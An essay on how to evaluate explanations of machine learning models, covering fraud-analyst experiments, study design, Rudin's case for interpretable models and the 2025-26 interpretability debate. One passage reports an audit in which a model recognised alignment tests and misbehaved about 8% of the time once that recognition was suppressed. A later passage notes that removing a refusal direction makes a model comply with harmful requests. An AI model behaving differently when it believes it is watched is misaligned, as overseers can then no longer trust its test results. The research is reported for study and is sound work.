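Two fraud detection studies show how much a result can depend on the experiment's design. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations on professional analysts who review suspicious online purchases, and found that the explanations made them more accurate. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under conditions closer to their real work.

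| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Analysts' options | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or pass to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Sham explanations | None | Random features, and irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase |
| Purchases reviewed per display | 200 or 300 | 500 |

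The new measure accounted for the value of each purchase. It also made accepting a fraudulent purchase nearly four times as costly as rejecting a legitimate one of the same value, because the shop loses the goods and pays a penalty.

This time the explanations did not help. Showing the analysts only the model's score cut their average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds and raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method added 6 to 16 seconds on average, with no significant change in accuracy or lost revenue. Sham explanations gave similar results. Yet the analysts said they were sure of 27 to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, and of 24% with the score alone.

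Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change removed the earlier benefit. With only three analysts, they could not assign different people to different displays. All three saw the plain data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice could have affected the comparisons. The researchers also settled the weights in their cost measure after the experiment, partly by consulting the analysts. The study is good evidence that the 2021 result was fragile, but it only weakly supports the claim that explanations can't help analysts detect fraud.

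### Choosing the comparison and the participants

Varying only the display is harder when experts are so scarce that each one has to use several displays. Different experts should then see the displays in different orders, and each expert should see new cases with each display.

The comparison group should have everything except the thing under test. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize an experiment in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than on their own. None of them saw the model's warnings without the explanations, so the benefit could have come entirely from the warnings. Adding a comparison with a sham explanation shows how much of an effect comes from having any explanation on the screen. Without the random heatmaps, the 10-point gain in the hotel task would have looked like proof that people had learned something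 from the highlighted words.

The participants should be the people who will use the display, or people with similar knowledge. Three fraud analysts have experience that 300 volunteers lack, but one analyst's habits can heavily affect the average of three. A lender could use volunteers to find confusing wording and save its loan officers for the main test.

### What participants need to know, and what they earn

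Researchers can call a decision bad only if the participant had enough information to make a good one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that participants need some way to learn how common each possible state of the world is, how the information on the screen relates to that state, and how their answers will be scored. Of 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI, 39 concluded that people had decided badly in some way. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to support that conclusion in at least one condition.

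Like Fok and Weld, Hullman and colleagues warn against judging a decision by its outcome. By their standard, a biopsy on a patient with a 90% risk is the right decision even if it finds nothing.

Researchers should pay participants according to the same measure they use in the analysis. If they paid doctors for every case of disease they found and deducted nothing for unnecessary biopsies, it would make sense for the doctors to biopsy everybody. Those doctors would score 0.30 under the utility in the biopsy example, but it would be unfair to conclude from that score that they were biased.

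Rewarding accuracy also encourages copying when the model is better than the participants. Lai and Tan paid a bonus for each correct answer, so the best way to earn more was to accept every prediction. Bansal and colleagues also paid for each correct answer on the reviews, but added a larger bonus for scores above 90%, which participants could not reach by copying a model that was right 84% of the time. Rewarding copying is fine if the real job is to follow a superior model, but if the goal is to catch the model's errors, payment should depend on catching them without rejecting right answers.

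### Errors, order and sample size

A model that is right 95% of the time makes about two errors in 40 cases, too few to show whether people notice them. Adding errors solves that problem but may change how people behave. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts used to seeing little fraud did worse in 2021 because half of the purchases were fraudulent. It is safer to keep the real error rate and spread more cases over several sessions, or to give different participants different errors. Researchers who raise the error rate should tell participants.

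The test should also show advice at the same point as the finished system will, because asking people to answer before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance. If the lender's screen will show the score next to the application, the officers in the test should see them together. A separate group can judge the same applications without the score to measure how well officers do alone, so the first group doesn't have to answer before seeing it.

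The number of participants depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. In the biopsy example, a hospital might decide that an explanation is worth having only if it captures a fifth of the room, so it would plan for a difference of 0.02. A common rule of thumb gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups:

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

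A study can be large enough to measure overall accuracy but too small to measure over-reliance. In Bansal and colleagues' study, individual accuracy on beer reviews had a standard deviation of 5 points in the comparison group. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes 16 × (5/2)², or 100 people per display, about as many as the study had. But the model was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews. If people catch about half of those errors, chance alone gives individual results a standard deviation of about 18 points. Detecting even a 5-point drop in the share of errors they catch would take more than 200 people per display.

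### A test for each goal

Guo and colleagues show that their framework also fits debugging, where the action is the repaired model and the utility is its accuracy on new data. They require only that there is a true state and that the person is uncertain about it, which excludes goals such as making applicants feel respected. For the goals in this table, researchers should randomly assign participants to a display and preregister their main measure.

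| Goal | Participants | Task | Measure | Comparison | Misleading success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | People who will have to work out its outputs | Predict outputs for new or altered cases | Share predicted correctly | Same cases without the explanation | The explanation gives away the output |
| Appropriate reliance | Loan officers | Decide on applications with the model's advice | Right advice followed and wrong advice rejected, as separate rates | Advice alone, and advice with a sham explanation | Scores rise because officers copy a model that is better than they are |
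| Error detection | Loan officers with their usual records | Flag wrong outputs that a careful person could find | d′, from errors flagged and false alarms | Same outputs and records without the explanation | Officers flag more errors because they flag more of everything |
| Debugging | Developers who don't know the fault | Examine a faulty model and a sound one, then repair the fault | Faults found, false alarms, and accuracy of the repaired model on new data | Same data, outputs and time without the tool | The instructions or the outputs give away the planted fault |
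| Changing a decision | Refused applicants, including some who cannot succeed | Choose changes within a limited budget | Share approved with their new details, and effort wasted on hopeless changes | Plain refusal letter | Applicants call the letter helpful but remain refused |
| Contesting a decision | Refused applicants, some with errors in their records | Decide whether to dispute the refusal, and on what ground | Valid and unfounded disputes, and refusals corrected | Plain refusal letter with the same access to records | Applicants dispute more refusals of every kind |
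| Checking for unfairness | Regulators or trained reviewers | Pick out discriminatory refusals, including some caused by a proxy | Discriminatory refusals reversed, and other refusals reversed | Same cases without the explanation, and refusal rates by group | Reviewers catch open use of sex but miss the proxy |

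## Is measured usefulness the right standard?

The tests in the last table all score an explanation by what people can do with it. But a lender might want a readable score even if it doesn't help its officers make better decisions, and a scientist might want to know how a network works before anyone has a use for the answer. Whether either is mistaken depends on what explanations are for.

### Explanations as a means

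Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, treats explanations as tools. He borrows the principle from philosophy that, given an aim, people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers that aim. Choosing a suitable method therefore requires specifying precisely what the explanation should explain and to whom. A loan applicant with no training in machine learning who asks why the lender refused her has no use for a detailed account of the model's internal processes. If she is also curious about machine learning, she may want that account too, so even one person can need two explanations. Buchholz criticizes the GDPR and the draft AI Act for demanding transparency without specifying its aim.

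His aims still concern what somebody comes to understand. According to Buchholz, Krishnan (2020) goes further and argues that words like "interpretability" and "transparency" lack precise definitions and hide the real goals, such as safety and non-discrimination. On that view, a regulator who can establish from refusal rates that a score is fair to women may not need to understand the score. Grote argues similarly about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he says a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it could stop the model from working on new patients or stop doctors from making good decisions with it.

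The best objection to measured usefulness as a standard is that a test covers only the aims somebody thought to name. A doctor who reads that a model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk can object even if nobody had planned to test for asthma. Buchholz could answer that finding unexpected faults is also an aim, and that researchers can measure it by planting faults without telling the participants. That is true, but researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of.

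### Readable by design

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should stop adding explanations to black-box models used for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would make the black box unnecessary. One that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which ones.

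An explanation that predicts a model's outputs correctly may still get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS. Because the imitation depended on race, ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only factors that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. Outsiders can't check by reading the model, because the company keeps it secret.

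She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful features, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. A program that searches for short lists of rules produced one that predicts arrests as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who fits one of these descriptions:

- a man aged 18 to 20
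- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- a person with more than three prior offences

Rudin describes this model as using only age and past crimes, but the first rule also uses sex. Anyone who reads the list can see this and object to it, which supports her case for interpretable models.

COMPAS, by contrast, needs more than 130 entries per person. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries at random, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 3% for a form with three entries. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If they used the three rules instead, they could see which factors were missing.

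The apartment experiments don't test the argument about faithfulness, which is a matter of logic, or the one about accuracy, which researchers can check by running both kinds of model. A readable model can also be worth having even if it doesn't help the average user. If a lender publishes its scoring model, for example, a statistician could find a fault that many loan officers had overlooked.

Rudin's own experience also suggests a benefit that a short session wouldn't reveal. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how well a team with black-box models would have done.

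But part of Rudin's case does depend on people using what they can read. Participants in the apartment experiments could read a perfectly faithful model, and in three of the four experiments this made them worse at correcting its big mistakes. A judge given three rules might also stop considering the individual defendant. Rudin's argument about faithfulness also addresses one kind of explanation, a second model that imitates the first. If a program changes an applicant's debt, runs the lender's model again and reports the new decision, the report is exactly right about that change, though it doesn't cover any other.

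### Understanding first, uses later

Nobody can replace a large language model with three rules. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, reports no sign that methods for building readable networks will become cheap enough for the most capable models. That leaves mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out what an existing network computes. Its researchers disagree about whether to demand practical results along the way.

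The DeepMind document announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda (2025) presented the change at the start of December in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on a "proxy task", a task on today's models that stands in for a goal on future ones. One example is finding a hidden objective that another team has planted in a model.

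The team's main evidence is its own disappointing work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team judged the autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a network's internal activity using few features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant in practice. The team learned more from testing them on tasks. It had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features were useful, however, for discovering things nobody had been looking for.

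Google DeepMind also points to an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity linked to this recognition, then subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of investment in them. Some of the misbehaviour may have come from the intervention itself, because interfering with a network can cause bad behaviour as well as uncover it. DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

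Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued the opposite the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives small and possibly misleading clues, while a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He argues that understanding matters most when outward behaviour can't separate two hypotheses, such as whether a model is scheming or not. He also argues that understanding should carry over better to future systems, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

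Gao still wants measurement. He wants to test whether an account of a network is complete and correct, for instance by disabling everything outside the parts that supposedly produce a behaviour and checking that the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers traced one simple behaviour to more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but the two results aren't directly comparable because his team trained new networks from scratch to be easier to read. He also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest tests.

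One reader replied under Gao's post that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question about a network with certainty requires knowing all the detail, to rule out that some other part changes the answer. The reader also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it is only to do better than methods that take less effort. This is a serious objection to any promise of certainty, but less so to Gao's research, which the reader wants to continue because it may hold up better on very different systems.

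Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the DeepMind team with the story of Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Venice were making spectacles, which were plainly useful. Galileo used Venetian lenses to build a telescope, and the Senate doubled his salary because the telescope could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, for no such practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was not idle, since he had long been wrestling with the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text.

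A commenter on the DeepMind post's Alignment Forum page made a similar point using Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. These examples show that research without a planned use can turn out to be very useful, but not how often this happens, because people rarely tell stories about research that produced nothing useful.

Machine learning itself provides a smaller example. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) notes that the discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a different kind of network. This is good evidence that understanding can lead to practical uses later. But it defends curiosity by its results, so it still applies the pragmatists' standard, while allowing more time for the results to appear.

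The most recent contribution, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026), tries to keep both. It proposes judging findings by whether they lead to decisions outside interpretability research that people would not otherwise have made. Its criteria are how precisely a paper describes the resulting action and how well it has tested that action. It also calls for comparisons with ordinary methods such as better prompts or further training, which often beat interpretability methods at steering language models in a benchmark it cites. In reply to Bau, it says that not all work is expected to be useful immediately, but that the field should keep track of usefulness.

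DeepMind acknowledges that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, as critics argue, and that its own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But it thinks curiosity already draws more researchers to this work than its value justifies, and it suggests exploring for about two weeks before looking for a task that could confirm the insight.

So the disagreement is largely about how long to wait for useful results and how many people should work on the research in the meantime, and neither side has data that would settle it. The two sides also agree about testing more than they acknowledge. DeepMind accepts a successful prediction about a network as a proxy task. For example, if a single direction makes a model refuse harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply. That experiment tests whether a claim is true, and it can succeed long before the claim helps anyone.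 Until then, it would be odd either to call the finding worthless or to advertise it as a tool for auditors.

### What the apartment researchers still wanted from transparency

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues still saw several reasons for designers to show their models rather than hide them. One is that people find a short, visible model easiest to predict. The other reasons are mostly untested, though some could be tested.

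One goal of interpretability is to rule out forbidden criteria. Policy makers may insist on seeing a model that judges use, to be sure that it doesn't rely on race. Reading the model is enough to check whether it uses race or sex directly, provided that the court uses the model it published. Proxies for race or sex are harder to find this way. Whether a defendant is entitled to see the model anyway is a moral and legal question that no experiment can answer.

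Another reason is to foresee the inputs on which a model will fail. The researchers did this when they used the visible price of a bathroom to invent an apartment that the model would misprice. But participants, who were trying to price the apartment rather than find a weakness in the model, were more likely to be misled when they could see the same weights.

This benefit is easy to test. Researchers could show some developers the weights and let others only query the model, then ask everyone to pick, from a large set of real sales with the prices hidden, the ten apartments that the model will misprice most. The score would be the model's error on those ten. The second group is needed because, with such a simple model, developers can change the number of bathrooms and watch the price jump without seeing the weights. Visible weights might help much more with a complicated model, or they might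 be too much to take in.

The last reason is that people may be more willing to use a simple model because they find it appealing. The researchers did not study this, and it could matter more than anything they did study. In their first experiment, the average error on ordinary apartments was $233,000 for people using a model with two visible weights, $234,000 for people using one with eight hidden weights, and $331,000 for people with no model. If 80% of valuers would use the model with visible weights but only 50% would use the one with hidden weights, the average errors across all valuers would be about $253,000 and $283,000. This $30,000 gap is nearly twice the largest difference between any two displays in the experiment.

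Researchers can test adoption by offering people a model and counting how many still use it months later, which is a stronger test than asking whether they would use it. Wider use is only good if the model is good, since an appealing display would persuade people to use a bad model just as well. Users also don't always get to choose. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction has little reason to sell a model made of three rules that anybody can apply for free.

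### Are the experiments too artificial?

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from short tasks, often done by novices with no stake in the outcome. Defenders of transparency can fairly say that twelve apartments are too few for anyone to learn to use a tool. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues add that their participants may have distrusted the short model because it ignored six facts shown on the screen. They suggest that participants might have changed their minds if told that those facts would not improve the model's accuracy.

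The objection is weaker against some conclusions than others. One careful experiment can refute the claim that showing people how a model works can only help them, but it can't establish whether visible weights would do harm in a valuer's office, or how much. Testing professionals isn't enough to establish this either, since the factory workers and radiologists who saw heatmaps while doing versions of their own jobs responded in different ways.

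Research on the insides of networks has the same weakness. Orgad and colleagues observe that many studies examine how a language model chooses a single next word, whereas people use these models to write whole texts. Gao thinks studying small networks will teach researchers how to read larger ones, but DeepMind's team worries about studying quirks found only in the small ones.

A year-long field study could reveal effects that a laboratory study can't. Officers might learn where the score tends to be wrong, or they might stop reading its explanations by the second month. The developers might use officers' complaints to correct the data, as Rudin's team did with the grid. To separate these effects from ordinary changes in the business, the lender could choose at random which branches get the readable screen first. Randomising individual officers would work less well, because colleagues at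 the same branch talk to each other.

The lender should log what officers open, how long they take and what they overrule. It still wouldn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a problem that laboratory researchers can avoid. To learn about some of them, it could lend to a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly have refused, but this costs money. Mistakes in the records are easier to study, because an auditor can check a sample of recorded late payments against the bank's computer logs, for both approved and refused applicants, and count how many of the false entries each group of officers caught.
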